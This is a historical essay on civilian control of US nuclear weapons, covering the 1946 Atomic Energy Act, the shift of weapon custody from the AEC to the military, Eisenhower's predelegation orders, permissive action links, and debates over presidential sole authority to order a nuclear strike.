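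The scare changed the committee's debate. By then the senators agreed that the United States should keep the secret of the bomb, although scientists insisted that there was no secret to keep. TIME's *All Over Again* described the remaining question as whether civilians or the military should guard the secret.

Groves persuaded Vandenberg to propose a military board alongside the commission. In March the committee backed the idea by ten votes to one, with only McMahon against. Morrow (1946), in *Brass Hats Scheme to Keep Control of Atomic Energy*, reported the vote for *The Militant*, a Trotskyist newspaper, and took it as proof that a "military clique" would stay in charge. He wrote that the board could appeal any of the commission's decisions to the president. The final law instead created a Military Liaison Committee of Army and Navy representatives that could object only on military matters.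 The Liaison Committee first had to convince the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy, both civilians, who could then take the dispute to the president.

The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 1 June. The House passed it on 20 July by 265 votes to 79, but added an amendment giving a military representative one of the commission's five seats. Vandenberg, who had won the military its liaison committee, now led the senators who insisted on an all-civilian commission, and the House backed down, as TIME reported. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August. At midnight on 1 January 1947 the AEC took over the Army's plants, laboratories and offices in thirteen states.

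### How the Act worked

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the commission the owner of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and of every plant that could make enough of either for a bomb. The commission could let a university or company hold some of the material, but never enough for a weapon. Private firms could still run the plants under contract, subject to frequent inspection. The Act also made it a crime for any "person" to make, acquire or transfer an atomic weapon without authority, and its definition of a person included government departments, so the Army needed permission just as a private company did.

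The second means of civilian control was the choice of commissioners. The president nominated all five and had to set out their qualifications, and the Senate had to confirm them. After a transitional period, they served staggered five-year terms. The president could remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, so disagreement with the White House was not a legal ground for dismissal. Commissioners could not hold another job, which ruled out serving military officers.

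Senators immediately used their power to confirm nominees. In early 1947 Robert Taft, a leading Republican, fought David Lilienthal's nomination as the first chairman. Scientists, religious groups and other citizens testified for Lilienthal, and the physicist Karl Compton warned that many scientists might leave the programme if he was rejected. TIME's *By Their Words* cited a *Washington Post* poll in which 68 per cent of the country's Republican newspapers supported him. Lilienthal got the post after the kind of public debate that had not been possible about Groves.

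The third means of civilian control was custody, the physical possession of the weapons. The commission would design and build bombs, and the president had to transfer to it "all atomic weapons and parts thereof" that the government already owned, so custody passed from soldiers to civilians.

The fourth lever belonged to the president. At least once a year he had to decide how much fissionable material the commission would produce. The commission could make weapons only with his express consent, renewed every year. He could order it to deliver weapons to the armed forces in whatever quantity he thought national defence required, or let the forces make their own. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that the Act covers only who makes and holds the weapons, not their use. Writers nevertheless often cite this part of the Act as the legal basis for the president's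 power to launch a nuclear strike.

The Act also gave eighteen members of Congress a legal right to be informed about the atomic programme. They sat on the new Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE), nine from each house, with no more than five of each nine from one party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and every bill on atomic energy went to the committee. During the war, seven members of Congress had known of the bomb because the War Department chose to tell them. The Act also allowed the courts to review the commission's decisions. As in wartime, however, Congress could set aside part of the budget for the commission to spend with no account other than its own certificate.

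### What the scientists lost

The December bill had promised the "free dissemination of basic scientific information", and one section said that such information could circulate freely. Y-12's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed* compares the bill with the final Act and finds that Congress dropped the section and rewrote the promise as a programme for the "control" of information. The Act defined Restricted Data as all information on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. Such information was secret from the moment it existed, even if no official had seen it.

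The Act's maximum penalties were heavier than the ten years in the May–Johnson bill, which the scientists had rebelled against, but the worst were reserved for people who intended harm. Someone who disclosed Restricted Data in order to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or execution if a jury recommended it. Someone who merely had reason to believe that a disclosure would harm the country or help a foreign one risked up to ten years. Any prosecution required the express direction of the Attorney General, which gave some protection against an overzealous security officer but none against a hostile administration.

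The Act also required the FBI to investigate people's "character, associations, and loyalty" before they could see Restricted Data, with temporary exceptions for those the Manhattan Project had already cleared. The 1974 law on plutonium workers that worried Ayres reused this phrase, following a pattern Congress had set 28 years earlier to protect information. Investigators later used this security system against several prominent scientists, including Oppenheimer, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016).

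The National WWII Museum is more positive, crediting the scientists with relaxing the restrictions on sharing knowledge. This is defensible by comparison with wartime, when almost nothing could circulate. The commission set up national laboratories that gave universities access to reactors and accelerators, and the Act required it to encourage research outside the government. But the scientists lost badly on secrecy compared with what McMahon had proposed in December.

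Secrecy also distorted the law because Congress did not know that it was breaking a promise to Britain. Roosevelt had promised Britain continued cooperation in wartime agreements, but the executive had kept the main one, signed at Quebec in 1943, secret from the Senate. The Act barred any exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Together with the rules on Restricted Data, this shut out Britain and Canada, which had helped to build the bomb. McMahon told Winston Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had known of the Quebec agreement, though he may have been flattering Churchill.

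The military kept more influence than McMahon had wanted. A serving officer had to head the commission's weapons division. The officers on the Military Liaison Committee had no vote on the commission's decisions, but the commission had to consult them on every matter that they themselves considered military, including the storage of bombs and the release of information about bombs.

### How civilian was the new commission?

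McMahon presented the fight as a choice between civilian and military control, and people continued to describe it that way. This was politically effective but imprecise, because May–Johnson would also have set up a commission under civilian authority. The bill's worse fault was the one raised in Szilard's petition, that hardly anyone outside the commission could see or correct what it did. The Act was clearly better in this respect. Senators could reject commissioners, a committee of Congress had a right to information, and the president had to take personal responsibility for production every year. The Act strengthened democratic control over independent experts at least as much as over generals.

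*The New World* (Hewlett and Anderson, 1962), the standard history of the episode, also needs to be read with some care. Later writers have relied heavily on it, but Richard Hewlett was the AEC's chief historian. He had access to classified files, but by his own account the agency's officials could change what he wrote, and the AEC had an obvious interest in presenting its creation as a triumph of principle. The wording of the Act is safer evidence, and it supports a more mixed verdict. Its opening section directs atomic energy towards public welfare, a higher standard of living and world peace, but "subject at all times to the paramount objective" of defence and security.

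The commission's early work followed that order of priorities, and the civilian agency manufactured arms from its first year. Research at Los Alamos and production at Hanford and Oak Ridge had slackened after the war. In March 1947 Truman announced that the United States would contain communism, and by that summer the commission had instructions to keep both plants producing fissionable material and to step up weapons research. Reactor work followed the same priorities. *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, covers work in the early 1950s on reactors for propulsion and plutonium production as well as for electricity.

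The law let an elected president decide how many bombs the commission would build, and no general could order any without him. This put bomb production under civilian command. It is weaker evidence of democratic control in the fuller sense, because the commissioners could not refuse the president's production orders and voters did not know how many bombs he was requesting.

Under the May–Johnson bill, the United States would probably have built about as many weapons, since the president and the rivalry with the Soviet Union would have been the same. Secrecy might not have been much worse either, since the final Act was also very restrictive. Daily management could have been quite different, with a military officer running the plants and laboratories. Some scientists might have left, as Fermi and Compton warned, and this could have slowed the weapons programme that the Army wanted to protect.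 These are guesses, but senators did take the scientists' reluctance into account.

The choice of bill probably mattered most for custody of the bombs. The May–Johnson bill would have given its commission the raw materials and the plants, but the National WWII Museum's list of the commission's proposed holdings does not mention finished bombs. Groves's objection to civilian custody suggests that he expected the Army to keep them. Under the Act, the bombs went to the AEC unless the president ordered otherwise, so the armed forces needed a civilian's approval to obtain them. Truman feared that the military might use them too soon and left almost the whole stockpile with the commission. But a president could order any number of bombs transferred to the military without the consent of Congress or the commission.

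## Did elected civilians keep nuclear weapons out of independent military control?

American presidents kept the authority to order a nuclear strike, but between 1950 and 1967 they transferred custody of the weapons from a civilian agency to the armed forces. While the agency held the bombs, officers could not start a nuclear war on their own because they had no bombs to use. Once the services had custody, civilians had to rely on officers' obedience, and later also on coded locks, to prevent unauthorised use.

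### Truman's claim to the decision

Presidential control over the use of atomic bombs began only after Nagasaki. Under General Groves's strike order of July 1945, which Secretary of War Stimson approved, the air forces were to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. Truman agreed informally to plans that others had made, and Groves later called Truman's decision "one of noninterference". On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported that the next bomb could be dropped in about a week. General Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, replied that it was "not to be released on Japan without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that day that he could not bear to wipe out another 100,000 people. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, treats Marshall's order as the most persuasive origin of the president's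 exclusive control.

For three years no written policy supported the order. In early 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg of the air forces wrote that the choice of times and targets would "probably" fall to the president. As late as May 1948 Kenneth Royall, by then Secretary of the Army, thought the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might authorise a nuclear attack on their own initiative. He asked for a ruling, and the State Department said the question had never officially come before it. That September a National Security Council paper, NSC-30, reserved the decision for the president. Congress had passed no law on the matter, so until then the best guarantee of the president's control was that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) held the bombs.

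### The 1948 dispute over custody

The armed services wanted to take custody of nuclear weapons from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Truman heard both sides on 21 July 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, a declassified 1975 study, summarises the arguments. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, said that splitting responsibility between two organisations risked confusion and delay if the enemy attacked, and that crews could trust a weapon only if they had handled it and knew its faults. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, replied that the bomb was a unique instrument with far-reaching political consequences, and that the AEC's scientists were better able to maintain and improve it.

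Truman refused the transfer two days later. He had already told Forrestal that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb. His budget director, James Webb, had watched Truman reprimand the Joint Chiefs in writing for ignoring instructions, and thought it would be terrible to give the bombs to "competing, jealous, insubordinate" services. Forrestal's diary contains a more political explanation, that Truman was thinking of the coming election and might reconsider afterwards. The election may have affected how he handled the request, but it cannot fully explain his refusal, because he still refused after winning. In April 1949 he told the AEC's scientific advisers that the matter would stay settled for as long as he had anything to do with it.

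Civilian custody of nuclear weapons was limited in practice. A Pentagon history of custody, published by the Nautilus Institute (2015), describes a storage site code-named Baker where eleven Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) employees worked with about 500 military personnel. The soldiers guarded the weapons and, under AEC supervision, inspected and maintained them. At least one AEC commissioner came to regard his agency's custody as "an empty concept". But it still mattered because the services could not lawfully take the bombs without an order from the president.

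### Korea, the first transfers and MacArthur

The design of the early bombs let Truman divide custody. A crew had to insert a capsule of nuclear material into a much larger assembly of explosives and electronics before the bomb could produce a nuclear explosion. Truman could therefore give the services the assemblies and leave the capsules with the AEC. On 14 June 1950 he approved the transfer of 90 assemblies for training. The Korean War began eleven days later, and by the end of July the services had 89 assemblies in Britain, ready for capsules that aircraft would bring from the United States. In January 1952 Truman approved storing assemblies at American bases in French Morocco, without telling the French.

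On 6 April 1951 Truman went further and authorised the transfer of nine complete bombs. According to Y-12 National Security Complex's *AEC and control of nuclear weapons*, he feared that Chinese and Soviet forces massing near Korea would drive the Americans out. Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor at the AEC, had expected Truman to consult him first, but Truman had already decided. Truman assigned the bombs personally to Vandenberg, now the Air Force Chief of Staff, as his representative, and they reached Guam in late June. He never let the services have more than these nine.

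Five days after authorising the transfer, Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, who had publicly challenged his policy of keeping the war limited. MacArthur had sent Washington a list of possible atomic targets the previous December. The historian Bruce Cumings has argued that Truman also wanted a reliable commander in place in case he decided to use the bomb. The dismissal is good evidence of civilian control in general, because an unpopular president removed a celebrated general and the Army obeyed. It is much weaker evidence of civilian control over nuclear weapons, because Truman had entrusted the nine bombs to someone else and MacArthur had none. The dismissal therefore didn't show what would have happened if a defiant commander had held them.

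### How the services gained custody

In September 1952 Truman approved guidelines that gave the military custody of weapons overseas, and of as many in the United States as it needed for "operational flexibility and military readiness". He left office before the guidelines had much effect, but Eisenhower applied them generously. In June 1953 Eisenhower approved sending capsules to Guam and aircraft carriers, and in December 1954 he approved spreading weapons among bases in the United States.

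The case for speed had become stronger since 1948 because the Soviet Union now had atomic bombs and aircraft to deliver them. The AEC estimated in 1953 that an order to release its weapons would take twelve minutes to get from the president to a storage site. Roger Kyes, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, objected that this assumed ideal conditions, and a practice alert in June 1955 revealed serious delays. From May 1956, a senior commander who declared a defence emergency could trigger the automatic transfer of all the AEC's finished weapons without specific approval from the president. A revised procedure in 1960 required an order from the Joint Chiefs or higher authority.

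Eisenhower tried to keep the most powerful weapons in civilian hands. From August 1955 the AEC retained custody of dispersed weapons with a yield above 600 kilotons, about forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb. AEC employees lived on military bases and kept the capsules in locked rooms or travelled with them. The services complained that this slowed them down and that a civilian aboard a warship might reveal what it carried. In 1956 the AEC agreed that military officers could act as its custodians on ships and aircraft, and in February 1957 Eisenhower extended the practice to all dispersed sites. Military officers then held all of these weapons, though the AEC kept formal custody. In early 1959 he transferred every dispersed weapon to the Department of Defense.

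The table gives the number of weapons in each organisation's possession, as Wainstein reports them, with the military share calculated from those figures.

| Year | AEC | Armed forces | Military share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1949 | 169 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
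| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

Arms Control Today's *Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons* puts the military share in 1959 at more than 80 per cent. The gap may partly reflect dates, since the table's figures are for the end of the fiscal year, in June, and the share was rising fast. By January 1961 it was about 90 per cent, according to a history quoted in *The President and the Bomb*. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson ordered the automatic transfer of all finished weapons to the Pentagon, which ended the AEC's custody of them.

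Representative Chet Holifield, a California Democrat on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE), protested in the House in February 1960. He blamed a "gradual step-by-step surrender" to military pressure, although he conceded that new technology had made the old procedures obsolete. Both points have some truth. The services made much the same case to Eisenhower as they had to Truman, and asked again whenever they got less than they wanted. But newer weapons had their nuclear material sealed inside, so civilians could no longer hold back a separate capsule. Eisenhower also reviewed and signed each authorisation himself, so the military got the weapons through an elected president's decision rather than by seizing them. However, his staff kept the numbers on separate sheets of paper that very few people saw.

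### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even after a surprise attack has destroyed headquarters and cut communications, and must never go off without that order, whether by accident or by anyone's choice. Specialists call these conflicting requirements the always/never problem. Storing bombs far from their aircraft makes unauthorised use harder, but it also makes it easier for an enemy to destroy the force before it can respond. Keeping bombs loaded on aircraft reduces that danger but leaves more people in a position to misuse one.

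In *Guarding the Guardians*, a standard study of nuclear custody, the political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes two kinds of civilian control. Under assertive control, civilians limit what officers can do, for example by keeping the weapons or the codes themselves. Under delegative control, they give officers the weapons and some discretion, and trust them to follow instructions. Assertive control favours preventing unauthorised use ("never"), while delegative control favours ensuring that the weapons can be used when ordered ("always"). Truman exercised strongly assertive control by insisting on AEC custody. Control became much more delegative under Eisenhower, and by the end of the 1950s delegation covered decisions about use as well as possession.

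### Eisenhower's advance orders

Predelegation is permission given in advance for commanders to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances without a new presidential order. Eisenhower began in 1956 by allowing American forces to fire nuclear weapons at bombers attacking the United States. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and instructions for commanders in late 1959. The National Security Archive, a private research group, obtained the papers through declassification requests and gave the public its first documentary proof in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

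The commanders who received this authority included the heads of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They could act if the country or its major forces were under attack and there was no time or means to get a decision from the president or his successor. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes the attacks that qualified, including missiles launched at the United States from a submarine and a major Soviet or Chinese assault on an area abroad that large American forces occupied. For attacks overseas, the instructions did not clearly require that the enemy use nuclear weapons first. If Soviet tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany and the president could not be reached, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear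 weapons first.

Eisenhower tried to reduce the risk. Commanders held the authority only until they could reach the president or his successor. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Draft) summarises a February 1957 draft that limited any use to necessary weapons and military targets and required an immediate report to the president. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Joint Chiefs told the Atlantic commander to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. Eisenhower tightened the wording over successive drafts and sent the Deputy Secretary of Defense to make sure the commanders understood it the same way.

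Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and Eisenhower wanted each to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Allied governments were not told. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected the orders to leak, and feared that allies would then demand restrictions on nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. Americans voted in at least five presidential elections without knowing that a general might lawfully begin a nuclear war. The first published reference to the orders appeared in the early 1980s, and officials released the text of the general instructions, with parts still blacked out, only in 2001.

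Eisenhower also worried that commanders would pass the authority further down. Notes of a 1958 meeting, released by the National Security Archive, record his concern that the commander of a single army in Europe might receive it without his specific approval. The worry seems to have been justified. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command as a Pentagon consultant, later wrote that Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander, had delegated the power to subordinates because his headquarters in Hawaii regularly lost radio contact with Washington and with its own ships and bases. This account rests largely on Ellsberg's recollection, but it shows how delegation can spread, since the reason for giving authority to a commander who may lose contact with the president also applies to an admiral who may lose contact with that commander.

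When John F. Kennedy took office in January 1961, his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate commander facing a large Russian attack could start a "thermonuclear holocaust" if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left Eisenhower's orders in force, and they still applied during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Robert McNamara, his Secretary of Defense, concluded afterwards that predelegation was against the national interest. He worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended updated orders to President Johnson, who approved them. The National Security Archive describes these orders as basically the same as Eisenhower's. Research by the analyst Bruce Blair indicates that some form of predelegation lasted at least until the late 1980s. *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, published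 in the Los Angeles Times in 1998, cites unnamed sources who said that elements of it still existed.

These orders were lawful and came from an elected president, so they did not formally break civilian command. In practice, though, an officer in the worst moments of a war would have had to judge, perhaps in minutes and with poor information, whether the conditions the president had chosen beforehand had been met.

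### The committee's visit to NATO bases

By 1960 control was weakest in Europe, where allied aircraft were armed with American nuclear weapons. Under a plan NATO adopted in December 1957, the United States supplied nuclear warheads for its allies' forces but kept custody of them until war. Officials defined custody as ensuring that nobody could get at a weapon without proper authorisation or an act of force. The supreme commander in Europe had allowed selected allied squadrons to keep two aircraft each on fifteen-minute alert, and a few weapons could be stored on or in the planes. At hearings in early 1960 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy accepted the definition, but its members seriously doubted whether it could still apply if an allied interceptor took off with an American weapon aboard.

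Late that year, Holifield and other JCAE members toured NATO bases. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went with them, later described allied fighter-bombers standing ready with American nuclear bombs, guarded by one young American with a rifle, who was not sure what to do if someone tried to take a plane. The official definition called for an act of force, but overpowering one soldier would have been enough. The committee doubted that this met the legal requirement of American possession, and in February 1961 it sent Kennedy a critical report.

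Agnew had learned that engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico, were working on a coded switch that could block a bomb's arming circuit. He told the committee, which urged the new administration to adopt the idea, and Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, supported it. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks, which became known as permissive action links (PALs), for American nuclear weapons in Europe. This was one of the clearest cases of legislators changing how the armed forces handled nuclear weapons. They could do so because the 1946 Act had given the JCAE a right to information, and because its members went to see the weapons instead of relying on the Pentagon's description.

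### Locks and pairs

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that breaks the arming circuit until someone enters the right code. Higher authority keeps the code and releases it with the order to use the weapon. The first PALs were fairly simple electromechanical switches. Later versions use longer codes, disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts, and are buried so deep that a thief would have to take the weapon apart to bypass them. A pilot or a foreign army can therefore hold a bomb without being able to detonate it. Arms Control Today cites Feaver's description of this as a change from "custody" to "assurance". Civilians no longer needed to hold the weapon if they could be confident that it would not work without their authorization.

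The two-person rule makes it hard for one disturbed or disloyal person to misuse a nuclear weapon. It forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon or its critical controls, and each member of the pair must know enough to spot a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers had to turn separate keys at almost the same moment, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another centre normally had to do the same before a missile would launch. The rule cannot stop a whole group that has agreed to disobey, or an ally's troops who seize a base, but a PAL can if they do not have the code.

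Neither measure fully solved the problem of predelegation. A commander with advance permission to use nuclear weapons can act on it only if he has the codes or can get them without the president. Planners therefore had to choose between giving commanders access to the codes, which made the locks less effective, and keeping the codes in Washington, where an attack might destroy them.

Many officers disliked permissive action links (PALs) because they feared that a code would arrive late, or never, and leave them with useless weapons during an attack. Some also took the locks as a sign that civilians did not trust them. Kennedy's order covered only Europe, where the presence of foreign forces made the case for locks hardest to resist. The Strategic Air Command relied on its own procedures for years before its bombs received PALs. The Navy held out longest, arguing that a submerged submarine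 might be unable to receive a code. Until the 1990s, the crew of a missile submarine could have launched without a code from outside. The need for many people on board to cooperate was a real obstacle, but civilians did not control it.

### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

The services could have accepted a lock and made it useless, as a disputed case from the Strategic Air Command suggests. McNamara had required a coded lock in the launch system of the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later an analyst, wrote in 2004 that the Command had set the code to eight zeros. By his account, crews had to confirm as a checklist item that the dials showed only zeros, and they did not receive real codes until 1977. Blair said that McNamara was shocked and outraged when Blair told him about the zeros.

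In a reply to Congress that became public in 2014, the Air Force said that eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair stood by his account. He had direct experience of the launch centres, his story fits the Command's known dislike of locks, and the Air Force, which holds the records, had an obvious interest in denying it. However, he was recalling procedures from three decades earlier. Without the checklists or code records from the time, his claim is plausible but unproven. Even if Blair was right, a single rogue officer could not have launched a missile, because a launch still required two officers and normally a second crew, but the civilian check that McNamara thought he had installed would have been missing.

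### Obedience and restraint

Historians know of no American officer who has used a nuclear weapon without authority. The services had thousands of weapons and never used them to defy or coerce an elected government. This matters because Harold Lasswell had predicted military rule. Slocombe finds that in every nuclear-armed country for which there is evidence, only the most senior political leaders can authorise nuclear use. The United States followed that rule throughout, though presidents loosened it by predelegation, which gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies.

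The absence of unauthorised use is much weaker evidence that civilians could have prevented it. In the late 1950s the services held most of the stockpile, the weapons had no coded locks, and several commanders had permission to fire in an emergency. Eisenhower hoped they would be cautious, but General Curtis LeMay, who led the Strategic Air Command until 1957, claimed that he was prepared to send nuclear-armed bombers on his own authority, according to Arms Control Today. He never did. The Soviet Union never launched the kind of attack that would have brought the advance orders into effect, so nobody knows how commanders would have interpreted them during one. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force went ahead with a test launch of a long-range missile. This was a blunder rather than disobedience, but a frightened opponent might not have been able to tell which it was.

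Civilians kept command of nuclear weapons, but for long periods this depended on officers' professional discipline and on the absence of a severe test. The United States began fitting locks to its weapons in Europe after 1962, but many bomber weapons went without them for years longer, and missile submarines could launch without a code from outside the vessel until the 1990s. Until these controls were in place, presidents relied on officers who could have used nuclear weapons without permission but chose not to.

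## What limits a president's power to order a nuclear strike?

The locks and two-person rules that stop officers from using nuclear weapons without permission do not restrain the president, who gives that permission. The president has sole authority to order a strike, whether to answer an attack or to start a nuclear war. Truman reserved the decision for himself in 1945, and no later president has given it up, though several delegated part of it to commanders in advance. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) attributes the power largely to policy tradition. Defenders of that tradition point to the president's role as commander-in-chief, and the Congressional Research Service considers the power inherent in that role. But John F. Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have the decision, and that "History had given him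 this power".

### From warning to launch

Planning for a nuclear strike begins years before any crisis. Each president issues guidance on the use of nuclear weapons or keeps a predecessor's, and military planners choose targets and weapons to fit it. Lawyers check each strike option against the law of armed conflict. The guidance is secret, but the Pentagon must send Congress an unclassified description. If an enemy launched missiles at the United States, the procedure would run roughly as follows, according to Knight-Boyle, who interviewed former officials.

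1. Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines almost at once, and warning teams judge how likely it is that an attack is under way. Ground radars can check the finding about ten minutes after launch.
2. Officers confer over secure lines and bring in more senior people until somebody adds the president. In a sudden, massive attack they would probably do this immediately.
3. If the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the officer in charge of the Pentagon's command centre opens a formal decision conference. The head of Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, would probably explain the options.
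4. The president picks an option from the "black book", which a military aide carries in a briefcase nicknamed the football. The president can also ask for a new plan, which planners can prepare fairly quickly if it involves only a few weapons.
5. The president reads out a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit", to prove his or her identity.
6. The command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. This could take one minute.
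7. Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe, and fire.

A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The choices are simple because Jimmy Carter complained that the original war plans were too dense to use in a hurry. A former aide to Bill Clinton compared the shortened version to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The Union of Concerned Scientists (2020) notes that nobody can recall a missile or make it self-destruct after launch.

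For a first strike, the president can skip the first two steps and ask for the options at any time. The card only verifies the speaker's identity, so it does not stop a president who has it from ordering an attack. Losing the card could delay a president who wanted to retaliate. Clinton reportedly lost his for months, and the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's from a hospital bin after a gunman shot him in 1981.

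The people around the president have different parts in the procedure, and none of them has a vote.

| Participant | Advice | Authentication | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Defense | If the president asks | No required part | Can object, but the order does not need the secretary's consent |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The president's main military adviser | Joins the conference that authenticates the order | Can object, but is outside the chain of command |
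| Head of Strategic Command | Explains the options | Receives the order | Must refuse an illegal order |
| Pentagon command centre | None | Checks the president's code | Must refuse an illegal order |
| Launch crews | None | Check the codes in the message | Must refuse an illegal order |
| Congress | If the president asks | None | None |

### Scarry's constitutional argument

Elaine Scarry made the most sweeping case against this arrangement in her book *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). In Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy*, she says the Constitution put two brakes on war by requiring Congress to declare it and the population to fight it. She reads the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, as a way of spreading military force among all citizens so that no ruler can use it alone.

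Scarry argues that soldiers have often used this second brake by refusing to fight. About 250,000 deserted from the Southern armies in the American Civil War, and after the First World War Winston Churchill complained that British soldiers would not let him intervene in Russia. A president can use nuclear weapons without the cooperation of an army. Scarry calls them "out-of-ratio" weapons because they let a very small number of people kill a very large number. She counts nine occasions on which presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon considered using them or came close to nuclear war. The public knew about only one of these at the time, the Cuban missile crisis. She concludes that the country must give up either the weapons or its constitution.

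*Bomb Control*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, finds the book's Second Amendment argument unconvincing because the founders had in mind weapons that individuals could handle, such as rifles and small cannon. It also notes that Congress has left presidents free to respond to emergencies, and that presidents have talked informally with congressional leaders about nuclear use when they had time.

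Congress gave up much of its war power for reasons unrelated to the speed of missiles, which is another problem with the claim that the bomb took that power away. Scarry observes that Congress has not formally declared war since 1945, but American forces fought for years in Korea and Vietnam with conventional weapons, and Congress could have voted on those wars. Scarry's point about soldiers is stronger, because a nuclear war could be over before most of the public knew it had begun.

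### Which limits come from the weapons themselves?

In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), Sterre van Buuren agrees with Scarry that nuclear weapons and democracy are incompatible, but she separates the limits that governments could remove from those they could not. She considers three ways citizens might control a decision, at least one of which must work in a democracy: electing representatives, working through organised groups and rival institutions, and taking part directly.

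Van Buuren thinks governments could avoid concentrating the decision in one person. The usual justification for giving one person this power is that incoming missiles might kill everyone with the authority to order retaliation. This matters only if a country has to retaliate, has to do it within minutes and has no other way to do it. Submarines can survive an attack and fire days or weeks later, and India has chosen a strategy of delayed retaliation. The justification doesn't apply to a first strike, because no missiles are on their way. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. A president facing sudden defeat on the battlefield might have less time, but still enough to consult a small group of legislators or judges.

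Citizens might instead agree in advance on when a president may use nuclear weapons, but bluffing is an obstacle. A nuclear threat deters an enemy who believes it, so a candidate who would never carry it out has to sound like one who would, and voters can't tell them apart. If voters openly decided that a president should threaten but never strike, their decision would weaken the threat.

The same desire to keep threats believable encourages governments to hide past decisions and disagreements. The American government takes an average of 57 years to declassify a nuclear document, too late for voters to punish the officials responsible. Van Buuren argues that both problems would shrink if a country relied on the mere existence of its weapons to deter attack. It could then debate its intentions openly and keep only technical details secret. She admits this would be hard to accept, because nobody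 can know beforehand how much deterrence is enough, and a wrong guess could be catastrophic.

No change of strategy would remove the other limits she describes. A nuclear attack takes minutes and needs few people, so citizens cannot stop it by dodging a draft or going on strike. A war with another nuclear power could also destroy the elections, courts and legislature that could hold the president to account. And the weapons threaten billions of foreigners who have no say in their use. In a shorter article, *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, van Buuren calculates that if every American and Russian could vote on a nuclear war, only about 6 per cent of humanity would have a say.

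These arguments differ in strength. The speed of a strike is a serious problem in every case, because a later vote cannot undo a strike. The destruction of democratic institutions is likely in a war between large nuclear powers, but much less likely if a president attacks a country without nuclear weapons. American courts and voters would then survive and could punish the president, but this would not help the victims. The exclusion of foreigners is also a problem with conventional wars and carbon emissions, which harm people who cannot vote in the countries responsible. It is an objection to letting each country's citizens decide such matters alone, even when they fully control their government.

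### Can voters hold a president to account?

Defenders of sole authority reply that the president is at least elected. Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, made this argument at a 2017 hearing, the record of which was published as *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019). He said that nuclear use had to be under political control, which was why no general, admiral or Defense Secretary could order it. That is a good reason to exclude generals, but a weaker reason to exclude other elected officials.

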